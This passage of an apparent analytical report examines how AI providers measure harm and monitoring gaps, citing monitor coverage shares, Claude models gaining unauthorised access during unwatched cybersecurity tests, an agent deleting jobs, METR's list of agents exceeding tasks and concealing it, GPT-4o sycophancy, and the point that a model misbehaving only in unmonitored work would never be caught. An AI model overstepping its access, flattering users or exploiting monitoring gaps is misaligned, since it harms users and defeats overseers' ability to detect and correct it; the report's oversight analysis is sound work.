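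Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. That is plausible, but the company has no monitoring record to confirm it. If the agent had read or copied sensitive data instead, nothing would have stopped working and staff might never have found out. Incidents discovered through the damage they cause are therefore a biased sample that underrepresents failures with no visible effects.

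### How much internal traffic Anthropic checks

ai.rud.is and thezvi also give the shares of internal traffic that Anthropic's automated monitors examined at the time of the August report. One monitor reads only what the model wrote, including its reasoning, and the other also reads the prompt.

| Internal traffic | Monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | Output only | 100% |
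| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Tool calls that could have a significant effect, from the most common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Any traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The second monitor also reads everything that the first one flags. These shares apply to most internal users, not all.

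Sampling a small share of calls is less of a problem for measuring a rate than for catching individual cases. If Anthropic picks 0.2% of 10 million calls at random, it has 20,000 to examine, enough to estimate the rate of a common problem quite well. But if 500 of the 10 million calls are serious cases, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains none of them. Even a large random sample also provides no information about traffic that the provider never samples.

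Cases can also disappear after a monitor flags them. Software filters the flags, and people read about 50 agent runs a week. According to thezvi, the filter cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. That may be a sensible trade when people can read only 50 runs, but it means that a high share in the table doesn't guarantee that a person will see a bad run.

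### Incidents in tests that nobody was watching

Anthropic's monitoring of its employees' agents also left out tests of the models. On 30 July 2026, the company reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the tests, which were supposed to have no internet access but did because of a misconfiguration. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially third-party ones. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

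Anthropic found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress wrote to ask whether the company could now affirm that these were the only ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth, which happened in January. The search had missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and staff found the incident when they came across this set in August while collecting material for METR.

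The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million (1.9%) to Claude for review. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding all four incidents is only weak evidence that the search has high recall. By the method used earlier for employee reports, a search that misses about half of all incidents would still find all four at least 5% of the time. Staff also knew about these four when they designed the search, so finding them is less surprising. The much wider coverage is probably the more important improvement, because the first search failed by leaving out transcripts.

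### What Anthropic has changed

Anthropic ended the classifier gap in April. According to ai.rud.is, the company now has controls that would very likely have stopped the unmonitored agents from skipping permission checks. In August, though, its monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of the sensitive computers.

By the end of that month, Anthropic had extended its monitoring to "most other forms" of internal agent use. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. For its high-risk tests, it added a classifier to detect attempts to escape the test environment and unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks any action it flags, ends the task and alerts a person. The company asked outside testers to check their network settings before each test and to monitor tests as they run.

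These changes address the known gaps, but "most" isn't a percentage, so an outsider can't calculate the new coverage. Outside review has been of limited help so far. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, not the underlying logs.

Graders that use less compute can also extend coverage. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation straight after replying. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the text. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. Since June it has revealed large-scale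 misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, which also makes mistakes, so it only approximates the method's recall. The method's 1% false positive rate also makes it more useful as a first filter than as a final judgement.

### Misuse spread across accounts and companies

Even with complete logs, an analyst who examines each account separately can draw the wrong conclusions. If one person runs 20 accounts, a count of abusive accounts will overstate the number of abusers, while each account may look only mildly suspicious. In its September report on misuse, Anthropic gives each actor a label, so a group counts once however many accounts it uses. This works only if investigators link the accounts correctly.

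Keeping records longer helps reveal such links. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has seen attackers use a customer's compromised account against that customer, and caught several of these attacks only by comparing many requests over time.

A company's records don't show what someone did with another company's model, however much it retains. A person might research a target with one system and write the fraudulent emails with another. Neither provider sees the whole fraud, and if both report it, an overseer who adds up their figures will count it twice. The companies could exchange details of suspected abusers, but some of those people might be innocent.

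### What happens after the chat ends

In the case of the deleted jobs, Anthropic saw the consequence but had no record of the cause. With most conversations, by contrast, a provider can read the advice but doesn't see the result.

Delays in reporting harm widen the gaps in the records. Suppose a user deletes a conversation about an investment, loses the money and complains three months later. A provider that removes deleted chats within 30 days can no longer check what its system recommended. The victim may also be someone who never used the system. A person who loses money to a fraudulent email usually can't tell whether an AI system wrote it, let alone which company's.

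The missing information is in bank accounts, hospitals and people's homes, so better logging won't capture it. A provider could survey a random sample of users some weeks later, though people who came to serious harm may be the least likely to reply.

### Putting a number on the gap

If a provider knows its coverage *c* and its grader's recall *r*, it can estimate how many cases it never saw. It catches a case only if the monitoring examines that conversation and the grader then recognises the problem:

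share of cases caught = *c* × *r*

With coverage of 70% and recall of 80%, the provider catches 56% of cases. If it has confirmed 100 cases, the estimated total is:

100 / 0.56 ≈ 179

About 125 of these would be in monitored traffic, where the grader missed 25. The other 54 would be in traffic that nobody checked. Even if both percentages are exactly right, chance alone could plausibly put the total anywhere from about 155 to 202.

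The estimated total number of cases is sensitive to the coverage figure. With 100 confirmed cases and 80% recall, the estimate is about 125 at the 99.9% coverage OpenAI reported for its coding agents. It rises to between 133 and 167 at the 75% to 94% coverage METR later estimated for internal agents.

Coverage also depends on the unit used to measure it. A provider that monitors 90% of its users may cover only half of its traffic if the other 10% are its heaviest users.

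### When unmonitored use is different

The calculation assumes that the problem is equally common in monitored and unmonitored use. If it is *k* times as common in unmonitored use, the estimate becomes:

total = (confirmed cases / *r*) × (1 + *k*(1 − *c*) / *c*)

The table applies this to the same 100 confirmed cases, with 70% coverage and 80% recall.

| Rate in unmonitored use, compared with monitored use | Estimated total |
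|---|---|
| No cases | 125 |
| One fifth as high | 136 |
| The same | 179 |
| Five times as high | 393 |
| Ten times as high | 661 |

The provider cannot estimate *k* from its own monitoring, and there are reasons to expect it to differ from 1. Unmonitored use may be safer if it consists mostly of simple tasks, such as translating product descriptions, or more dangerous if it includes experimental agents or if people who intend harm prefer services that keep no records. Estimating *k* requires examining a random sample of the unmonitored use. Until that is done, a range such as 125 to 661 reflects the uncertainty better than a single estimate of 179.

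Anthropic's case that it would notice a seriously misbehaving model depends on a similar assumption. As *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains, the company argues that a model causing harm would probably try many times. Many of these attempts would occur where there is monitoring, so staff would probably detect at least one and could then respond. If each attempt has the same independent chance of detection, the chance of catching at least one of *n* attempts is:

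1 − (1 − *cr*)ⁿ

With 70% coverage and 80% recall, the chance of detecting at least one of three independent attempts is 91%. If coverage falls to 0.2% and recall stays the same, the chance is 15% over a hundred attempts.

But one model's attempts are unlikely to be independent. If it misbehaves only in a kind of work that nobody monitors, the chance of detection stays at zero however many attempts it makes. The argument is stronger for a model that misbehaves in all kinds of work. thezvi is also sceptical of the argument, because Anthropic noticed the incidents in its cybersecurity tests only after OpenAI's disclosures prompted it to search old transcripts.

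### What outside reports can add

People outside the company can report problems that its monitoring doesn't cover. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had gained access to models they weren't supposed to use. The Next Web reports that the access had lasted several weeks and that the company contained it within 90 minutes of finding out. Such tips can be very valuable, but they depend on someone noticing the problem and choosing to report it, which a user who is getting help with a crime won't do.

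Like the employee reports at OpenAI, outside reports can test a provider's estimate of the share of cases it catches. Suppose outsiders report 30 genuine cases, and the provider had already detected 12 of them. That suggests it catches 40% of cases, not the 56% it calculated from coverage and recall. If it detected 100 cases in all, the estimated total number of cases would be 250 instead of 179. Thirty reports are too few to rule out the provider's figure, since the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 59%. It could be lower still if outsiders mostly notice obvious cases.

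Public databases collect reports about many companies. Members of the public submit reports to the AI Incident Database, mostly based on news articles, and editors review them. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find and classify news stories. Both therefore depend on journalists' judgements about what is interesting.

For example, the OECD monitor covers Anthropic's August report in *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026). The entry's AI-generated summary covers an unreleased model called Model 2, recent cyber incidents and the risks of automated research, but doesn't mention the 133 million exchanges without biological-weapons classifiers. Most news coverage had led with the misalignment rating, which The Next Web considered less serious than the classifier gap. The summary also says that Anthropic is withholding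 Model 2 because of safety concerns, while thezvi, who read the full report, considered several possible reasons.

Counts of entries are also hard to interpret. One entry may describe a company's report about many incidents, while another describes a single rude reply from a chatbot. If the number of entries doubles in a year, AI systems may have caused more harm, more people may have used them, or newspapers may have assigned more reporters to the subject.

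A smaller list with stricter criteria can be more informative. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores each case for how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it tried to hide this. It includes 25 incidents with elements of both. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence from their logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all of the incidents "if applied".

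That is encouraging for providers that do monitor their agents. But an incident in which an agent erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear on the list, so the absence of such cases is only weak evidence that they don't happen.

### What wider logging would reveal, and what it would cost

The simplest way to close many of these gaps would be to record more and keep it longer. Anthropic could investigate the contractor chats and the cybersecurity tests because it still had the transcripts, but it couldn't do the same for the agent that deleted jobs. If providers kept records longer, they could also link requests that look harmless on their own and rescore old conversations with better graders.

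Wider access would help outsiders too. OpenAI acknowledges that companies usually can't share real conversations with them, and the cluster summaries Anthropic has shared instead can hide rare problems.

The burden of storing and reviewing conversations falls mostly on users who have done nothing wrong. They tell chatbots about illnesses, debts, affairs and suicidal thoughts. A hacker could steal any stored conversation, an employee could misuse it, or a court could demand it. Most flags for a rare problem are false alarms, so reviewers would mostly read harmless conversations. Some users would stop asking for help if they expected a stranger to read the request.

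Wider logging can reduce what a provider sees. ai.rud.is expects some highly regulated customers to leave Anthropic over its 30-day retention rule. If they switch to models they run themselves, Anthropic will log a larger share of its own traffic but see less of how people use AI.

How much logging is justified depends on its purpose. A provider trying to find one person planning an attack has to check nearly everything and be able to identify the account. Estimating a rate requires only a random sample, with no names attached. For example, a provider could have a grader score 1% of temporary chats, keep the totals and delete the text as usual.

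This would work well for common problems. For rare problems, someone would have to read the flagged chats before they were deleted, because afterwards nobody could tell the few real cases from the false alarms. A provider could ask users for permission first, though people with something to hide would be the most likely to refuse.

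## Whether a metric measures the harm it stands for

A provider that records every conversation and grades each one perfectly can still misjudge the risk, because what it counts may have little to do with the harm. Overseers want to know how many people an AI system injures, misleads or isolates. The provider can't observe these harms directly, so it relies on proxies it can count, such as dangerous replies, thumbs-down ratings and banned accounts.

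### From a reply to an injury

Bad advice from a chatbot usually causes harm in four steps: the model gives a bad reply, the user believes it, the user acts on it, and someone gets hurt. The number of injuries is therefore:

injuries = bad replies × share believed × share of those acted on × share of those that injure someone

Suppose a chatbot states the wrong dose of a medicine 10,000 times in a month. If users believe 40% of these doses, act on 10% of the ones they believe, and fall ill 5% of the times they act, 20 people fall ill. The provider then releases a new model that states only 6,000 wrong doses a month, but explains them so convincingly that users believe 80% of them. If the other rates stay the same, 24 people fall ill. The provider's dashboard shows 40% fewer wrong doses, although illnesses have risen by 20%.

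Most metrics cover only the text of the conversation. A grader that finds wrong doses counts bad replies, and OpenAI's mental health estimates describe what users wrote, not how ChatGPT affected them. The share of users who believe a reply and act on it can change without changing either figure.

### Construct validity

Social scientists often have to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as poverty or intelligence, which they call constructs. A measurement has construct validity if it captures the construct and not something else, though Jacobs and Wallach (2019) stress in *Measurement and Fairness* that this is always a matter of degree. They distinguish validity from reliability, which means getting similar results from similar inputs. Bathroom scales that always show five kilograms too much are reliable, but they don't show a person's true weight.

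One example is software that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted which patients would cost the most, on the assumption that they needed the most care. But Black patients often had less access to care, so they cost less than white patients with the same needs. Only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were Black. Predicting cost more accurately would not have solved this, because cost understated Black patients' needs.

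Another example is COMPAS, which US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It counts new arrests as reoffending, so it misses crimes that lead to no arrest and includes arrests of innocent people. Measuring misuse by counting banned accounts has the same weakness.

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to AI by separating four things that developers often treat as one: the broad concept, an explicit definition of it, the instruments that measure it, and the resulting numbers. For emotional reliance, the broad concept covers everything people might mean by relying too much on a chatbot. The definition might be an exclusive attachment that damages the user's other relationships. The instrument is a grader, and the number is the share of users it flags.

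Comparing a grader with human labels tests only whether the instrument fits the definition. A psychiatrist who thinks the definition is wrong has no reason to be impressed by 99% agreement. Wallach and colleagues therefore recommend several kinds of test, including these:

- Content validity: does the metric cover the important parts of the harm, and nothing else?
- Convergent validity: does it agree with other sound measures of the same harm?
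- Discriminant validity: does it differ from measures of other things? If a grader for emotional reliance flags nearly every long conversation, it may be measuring length.
- Predictive validity: does it predict related facts outside the metric, such as whether flagged users later see less of their friends?
- Consequential validity: what happens when people start using the metric?

### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

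In January 2026, Anthropic published an attempt to measure a harm much more abstract than a wrong dose. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, define a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. The researchers looked for conversations with Claude that could push users in any of these directions. Anthropic gives the rates of severe cases:

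| Kind | Example | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a conspiracy | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgement distortion | A user relies on Claude to decide who is right or wrong | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | A user leaves many personal decisions to Claude | 1 in 6,000 |

The sample contained about 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed those that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the remaining 110,233 as none, mild, moderate or severe on each kind of distortion. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software.

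To test the grader, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales: the three kinds of distortion and four related factors, such as attachment to Claude. Opus gave the same rating in 74% of the 350 comparisons and was within one level in 96%. A grader that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe", so the 96% is limited evidence of accuracy. In a separate test, Haiku wrongly removed about 12% of the conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

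Fifty conversations are far too few to confirm a rate of 1 in 1,300. Opus flagged about 1,140 severe cases of reality distortion among the conversations it rated, and a false positive rate of 1% would produce nearly that many. Even if Opus rated 50 harmless conversations without error, that would be consistent with a false positive rate of up to 6%. Sharma and colleagues warn readers not to treat the rates as precise. The rates are better evidence that such conversations exist, and that they are more common in personal matters than in technical ones.

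One of the study's seven scales also clearly failed on discriminant validity. It was meant to measure whether users treated Claude as an authority over them, but it picked up the reverse as well. When the researchers grouped the flagged conversations, the second most common pattern was users making Claude call them "Master", which the rate alone would not have revealed.

### Potential and actual harm

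The rates in the table measure what Sharma and colleagues call disempowerment potential. A conversation has this potential if it could lead someone to a false belief or an action they wouldn't endorse. Whether it actually does depends partly on the person's values, which a transcript seldom reveals. The researchers compare this with a visit to a doctor, who controls the patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient knows about the illness. That creates the potential for disempowerment, but a good doctor uses that power in the patient's interest.

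The researchers also searched for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user expressing regret or describing actions based on a false belief. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. That is about one in ten of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, and about one in 50 of those with moderate or severe potential for action distortion. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, and regretted it immediately.

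Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably underestimates. Someone who regrets a message a week later may never tell Claude, and someone who has adopted a false belief doesn't know that it is false. These are convincing reasons to expect missed cases, but the researchers tested these particular graders on only a handful of real examples, so false alarms could partly offset the missed cases. They also examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't connect advice in one conversation with a decision mentioned in a later one.

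Disempowerment potential was more common when users seemed vulnerable, attached to Claude or dependent on it. Most psychologists would expect this pattern, so it supports the metric's validity. However, the same model rated disempowerment potential and the user's state from the same text, so an unusually emotional conversation could have received high ratings on both. A survey of the users would have been a more independent check.

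### Why users liked the flagged conversations

Sharma and colleagues ran the same graders on more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern was similar across topics, so it isn't just a result of people rating conversations about relationships more favorably than ones about programming.

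The ratings were different when the harm seemed to have happened. Users who appeared to have acted against their own values or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs gave a thumbs-up less often than average. But users who had adopted false beliefs still gave a thumbs-up more often than average. A rating can reflect a bad outcome only if the user has recognised it, and people who still believe Claude's mistake have no reason to complain.

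The ratings don't prove that users prefer disempowering replies. They apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. Some users may also want to hand over a decision, as they might to a trusted friend.

In the same rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues are cautious about this trend. The rise came at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the releases can't fully explain it because it continued gradually for months. A shift towards personal topics can't fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within the riskiest topics.

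The rise in the share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential may reflect a change in who gives ratings and why. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 rated conversations have disempowerment potential, and another 400 are complaints about basic errors. If better models eliminate 300 of those complaints, the share with disempowerment potential rises from 5% to about 7%, though there are still 50 such conversations. Users may also have become more willing to discuss private problems. Anthropic deletes ordinary conversations too soon for anyone to check the trend in a random sample of past traffic.

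### OpenAI's sycophantic update

The ChatGPT update mentioned earlier, a version of GPT-4o released in April 2025, shows the risk of a provider relying on users' approval. The model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before releasing a model update. The updated model did well on the company's standard tests. In an A/B test, a small group of users received the new version while others kept the old one. The new version seemed popular, judging by thumbs ratings, side-by-side comparisons and how much people used it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and released the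 update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and the problem was clear by Sunday. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

The update had done well on ratings, comparisons and usage, but these metrics share a flaw because they all depend on whether people like the replies. Jacobs and Wallach warn about this kind of agreement between metrics, using the example of COMPAS. Its scores would probably match those of other software that also counts arrests, but the match would give no information about unrecorded crimes. OpenAI had also trained the update on thumbs ratings, so good ratings in the A/B test were partly a sign that the training had worked.

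OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a release even if A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Giving more weight to testers' impressions is probably the most useful change, because a sycophancy test can detect only a fault that OpenAI already knows about.

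### When a metric becomes a target

The sycophantic update is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A proxy usually reflects both what people care about and other things, and a company that works to improve the proxy may improve only the other things.

Suppose users' ratings depend equally on how useful a model is and how much it flatters them, and these two qualities vary independently between candidate versions. Ratings and usefulness then have a correlation of 0.71, which many analysts would accept as good evidence for the metric. But if the provider always releases the version with the highest ratings, on average half the improvement in ratings will come from flattery. That share will be larger if flattery is easier to increase than usefulness.

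Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's own training signals, a preference model, encourages disempowering answers. A preference model predicts which reply people would prefer, and developers use its scores to train other models. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and selected the answers that the preference model scored highest. These included about as many disempowering answers as a random selection, so the preference model did little to encourage the behaviour but didn't discourage it.

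Safety metrics can degrade in the same way. A team that has to reduce its number of flags can do so by making the system safer or by raising the grader's threshold. If developers train a model against a grader, the model may learn to phrase bad advice in ways the grader misses. If they aim for a higher refusal rate, the model may start refusing nurses who ask about overdoses. A provider can guard against this by keeping at least one measure, such as human review of random conversations, out of both training and staff targets.

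### What a controlled trial adds

A provider may find that its heaviest users are also its loneliest. The chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may use chatbots more. Researchers can separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to different conditions.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a trial, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks, by text or with one of two voices, and to talk about personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The assigned conditions made no significant difference to these outcomes, but people who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

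That last result isn't evidence of cause, because the participants decided for themselves how much to use ChatGPT. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse for people than not using it.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a companion paper by Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), reports that voice users had better well-being than text users who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. Participants chose how long to use it after being assigned to voice or text, so people with equal usage in the two groups may have differed in other ways, which weakens the comparison.

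A later trial did compare using AI with giving it up. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, with a browser extension blocking the main services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group. This is a small effect. If scores follow a bell curve, someone from that group would be less lonely than someone from the one-day group about 53% of the time. The 14-day group also met more people in person, but its emotional state didn't change significantly.

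Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, but only 442 people were still answering. Dropout already differed between the groups at the end of the main trial, when 86% of the 14-day group completed the survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. This could bias the result if lonelier people were more likely to leave one group than the other, though the estimates were similar when Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this. Participants also knew which group they were in, and some may have made a special effort to see friends.

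Most participants in the trial used ChatGPT for ordinary tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some people who gave up AI asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues instead. If the effect is real, part of the harm comes from conversations with other people that never took place. A grader could correctly label every ChatGPT conversation as harmless and still miss that harm.

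Other products may have different effects. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a well-being app for students. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, but faster among students with the app. Without a control group, the developers could have credited the app with the whole improvement, including the part that came from students making friends.

Trials are expensive and usually short, so observational studies are still needed for long-term effects. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and followed up about a year later, but only 439 answered the second survey. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. Some users may also have turned to chatbots because their friendships were already failing.

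### How averages hide harm to a few people

Even a well-run trial can miss a severe harm if it affects few people. Suppose a chatbot makes 99% of its million users happier by 0.02 standard deviations and the other 1% unhappier by one standard deviation. Average happiness rises by about 0.01 standard deviations, while 10,000 people become much worse off. A trial of 981 people would include about ten of them, or roughly one for each of the nine combinations of voice and topic in the MIT trial.

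Emotional use of ChatGPT seems to be concentrated among a small number of users. Phang and colleagues ran automatic graders on more than 3 million conversations, looking for signs such as affectionate language or requests for support. These users accounted for a disproportionate share of the signs, while most people used ChatGPT in neutral or practical ways. The researchers recommend studying specific groups of users as well as the whole platform.

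A/B tests have the same weakness. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, a commentary on OpenAI's update, argues that they go wrong when the best result for the typical user is far from the best on average. Mild flattery may please nearly everyone but seriously harm someone who is losing touch with reality. If each user's thumbs-up counts equally, the pleased majority will outweigh that person.

A provider can reduce this problem by reporting the extremes. It could publish the share of users with five or more flagged conversations in a week, or a separate rate for the heaviest 1% of users. This requires linking conversations to accounts, but not keeping their text. Phang and colleagues linked only the graders' labels to an internal user number.

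### What common metrics can and can't show

A rise in any of the metrics below can have several causes, and some of them are good news.

| Metric | What a rise may mean | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | More dangerous requests, or a more cautious model | Whether the users meant harm, or found the answer elsewhere |
| Flags per million conversations | More problems, a more sensitive grader or different users | Whether anyone believed the replies or acted on them |
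| Accounts banned | More misuse, better detection or stricter rules | How much misuse remains, or how much harm the bans prevented |
| Thumbs-up rate | More useful replies, or more flattering ones | Harm that users notice later or never |
| Complaints | More faults, more users or an easier complaint form | Harm to people who don't recognise it or never used the system |

Analysts can rule out some explanations by combining metrics. If refusals double while an unchanged grader finds the same number of dangerous requests, the model has probably become more cautious. But more metrics from the same conversations won't show what happened to users afterwards.

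### When an imperfect proxy is good enough

Wallach and colleagues take the practical view that no metric is valid for every purpose and that the evidence for a metric should be stronger when more depends on it. Providers can object that every metric is imperfect and that they have to decide on releases now. Wallach and colleagues discuss a version of this objection, that current tests are flawed but "kind of work", and answer that this is no longer sufficient as AI spreads into more areas of life.

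A weak proxy may be fine for choosing which conversations a reviewer reads next, because a mistake wastes only a few minutes of the reviewer's time. OpenAI's use of worsening mood to find bad replies is an example. If a provider wants to tell its board that harm has halved, it needs evidence that the metric rises and falls with the harm.

A provider can get that evidence by contacting users later. Suppose a grader looks for emotional dependence, and the provider surveys 500 flagged users and 500 unflagged ones after three months. If 60 of the flagged users (12%) and 15 of the others (3%) have withdrawn from their friends, the flagged users' risk is four times that of the unflagged users. Phang and colleagues did something similar on a smaller scale when they compared their graders' results with users' survey answers. The two were correlated, but the survey was voluntary and measured what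 users said about themselves at the time, not what happened to them later.

A proxy can predict a harm even when lowering the proxy doesn't reduce the harm. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so they prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs, the drugs suppressed the beats, but more than twice as many patients died on them as on a placebo. Similarly, a chatbot that discourages users from expressing affection might reduce flags for dependence without making anyone less dependent.

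A provider can check whether a safeguard that reduces flags also reduces harm by introducing it for a random half of its users, then counting flags and measuring harm with a follow-up survey. If both fall, the provider has good reason to use flags as a quick guide to that safeguard's effect. It should repeat the survey after a major model update, since a more persuasive model can do more harm with the same number of flags.

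## Putting the results in a report for boards and risk committees

The analyst has to pick out the few facts that could change the decision, because a board member may have ten minutes to read about a risk and will never look at the logs. Even a well-tested metric can lead to a bad decision if its readers don't know what it covers or how uncertain it is.

### What overseers need to know

Most decisions about a risk depend on the answers to these questions:

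- How often does the problem occur, per message, conversation or user, and how uncertain is the estimate?
- How much of all use does the figure cover?
- What share of real cases does the grader find?
- How serious are the cases, and whom do they affect?
- Has anyone changed the grader, the policy or the sample since the last report?
- What do staff propose to do, and what would it cost?

Banks have faced the same problem for longer than AI providers. After the financial crisis that began in 2007, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, published 14 principles in *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2013), usually called BCBS 239. BCBS 239 includes a good test for what to leave out of a report, which is that a bank may omit information only if the board would have made the same decision with it.

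### A poor report and a better one

Suppose an invented provider runs a chatbot that sometimes states a dangerous dose of a medicine. Its risk committee receives this report for March:

> Safety flags fell 30% in March, from 15,570 to 10,899. Our overall safety score rose from 88 to 92. Risk is low.

Every number in it is correct. The next version describes the same month, using the 10 million conversations from earlier sections:

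> In March, our chatbot stated a dangerous dose of a medicine in about 1.0 per 10,000 conversations (95% interval 0.8 to 1.2), or about 1,000 of the 10 million we monitored. We estimate that about 100 of these doses (40 to 190) could have put someone in hospital, which is above the limit of 50 a month that the committee set in January. About 40% of the confirmed cases concerned children. We can't tell whether the rate has changed since February. Flags fell by 30% because we replaced the grader on 1 March. With the new grader, February's rate was 0.9 per 10,000 (0.7 to 1.1). A pharmacist read 1,000 of the 10,899 flagged conversations and confirmed 83 cases. The grader found 90% of 200 known cases, but real ones may be harder to recognise. We don't monitor business customers, who have 20% of all conversations and would have had about 250 more cases if their rate was the same. Nobody has reported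 an injury, but we would seldom hear of one. The head of safety has limited answers about children's doses to text from a licensed drug reference. We ask the committee to delay the April release by two weeks so that we can do the same for adults' doses. We will report the new rate on 15 May, measured in the same way.

A committee that read only the first version would probably have moved on to the next item without seeing the second version's request to delay a release.

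The two versions differ most on whether anything improved. The new grader raises fewer false alarms, so flags would have fallen even if the chatbot's behaviour had not changed. To make a fair comparison, staff ran the new grader on a saved random sample of a million conversations from February. It flagged 1,080, and the pharmacist confirmed 81. Allowing for chance in both months, the true change could plausibly be between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4 per 10,000 conversations.

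The first version also counts flags, about 92% of which are false alarms. A committee member who took each flag for a dangerous dose would think the problem was about eleven times as common as it is. The second version reports cases rather than flags, with a denominator and an interval.

Severity matters more to the decision than the total, because most of the 1,000 doses might cause nothing worse than nausea. The pharmacist judged only eight of the 83 confirmed cases serious enough for hospital treatment, so the range for serious cases is wide. If the grader's recall were 60% instead of the 90% found in the test, the estimate would rise to about 145 serious cases.

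The details about children and cost give the committee a choice to make, which a report saying only "risk is low" would not. If serious cases are split between children and adults in the same proportion as other cases, fixing only children's doses would leave about 60 serious cases a month, still above the limit. The committee can accept that for a few weeks or delay the release.

The longer version leaves out the formula, the grader's false positive rate and the pharmacist's instructions. These belong in an appendix, where a sceptical reader can check them.

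### Why a single score misleads

The first version also reports a safety score of 92. Boards like such scores because they are easy to compare from month to month, but a score combines different harms, and somebody has to decide how much each one counts. In this invented example, minor rule-breaking halves while dangerous doses triple, so the score can rise even though the system has become more dangerous.

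| | Last month | This month |
|---|---|---|
| Minor rule-breaking per 10,000 conversations | 40 | 20 |
| Dangerous doses per 10,000 conversations | 1 | 3 |
| Total if a dose counts the same as a minor case | 41 | 23 |
| Total if a dose counts 10 times as much | 50 | 50 |
| Total if a dose counts 100 times as much | 140 | 320 |

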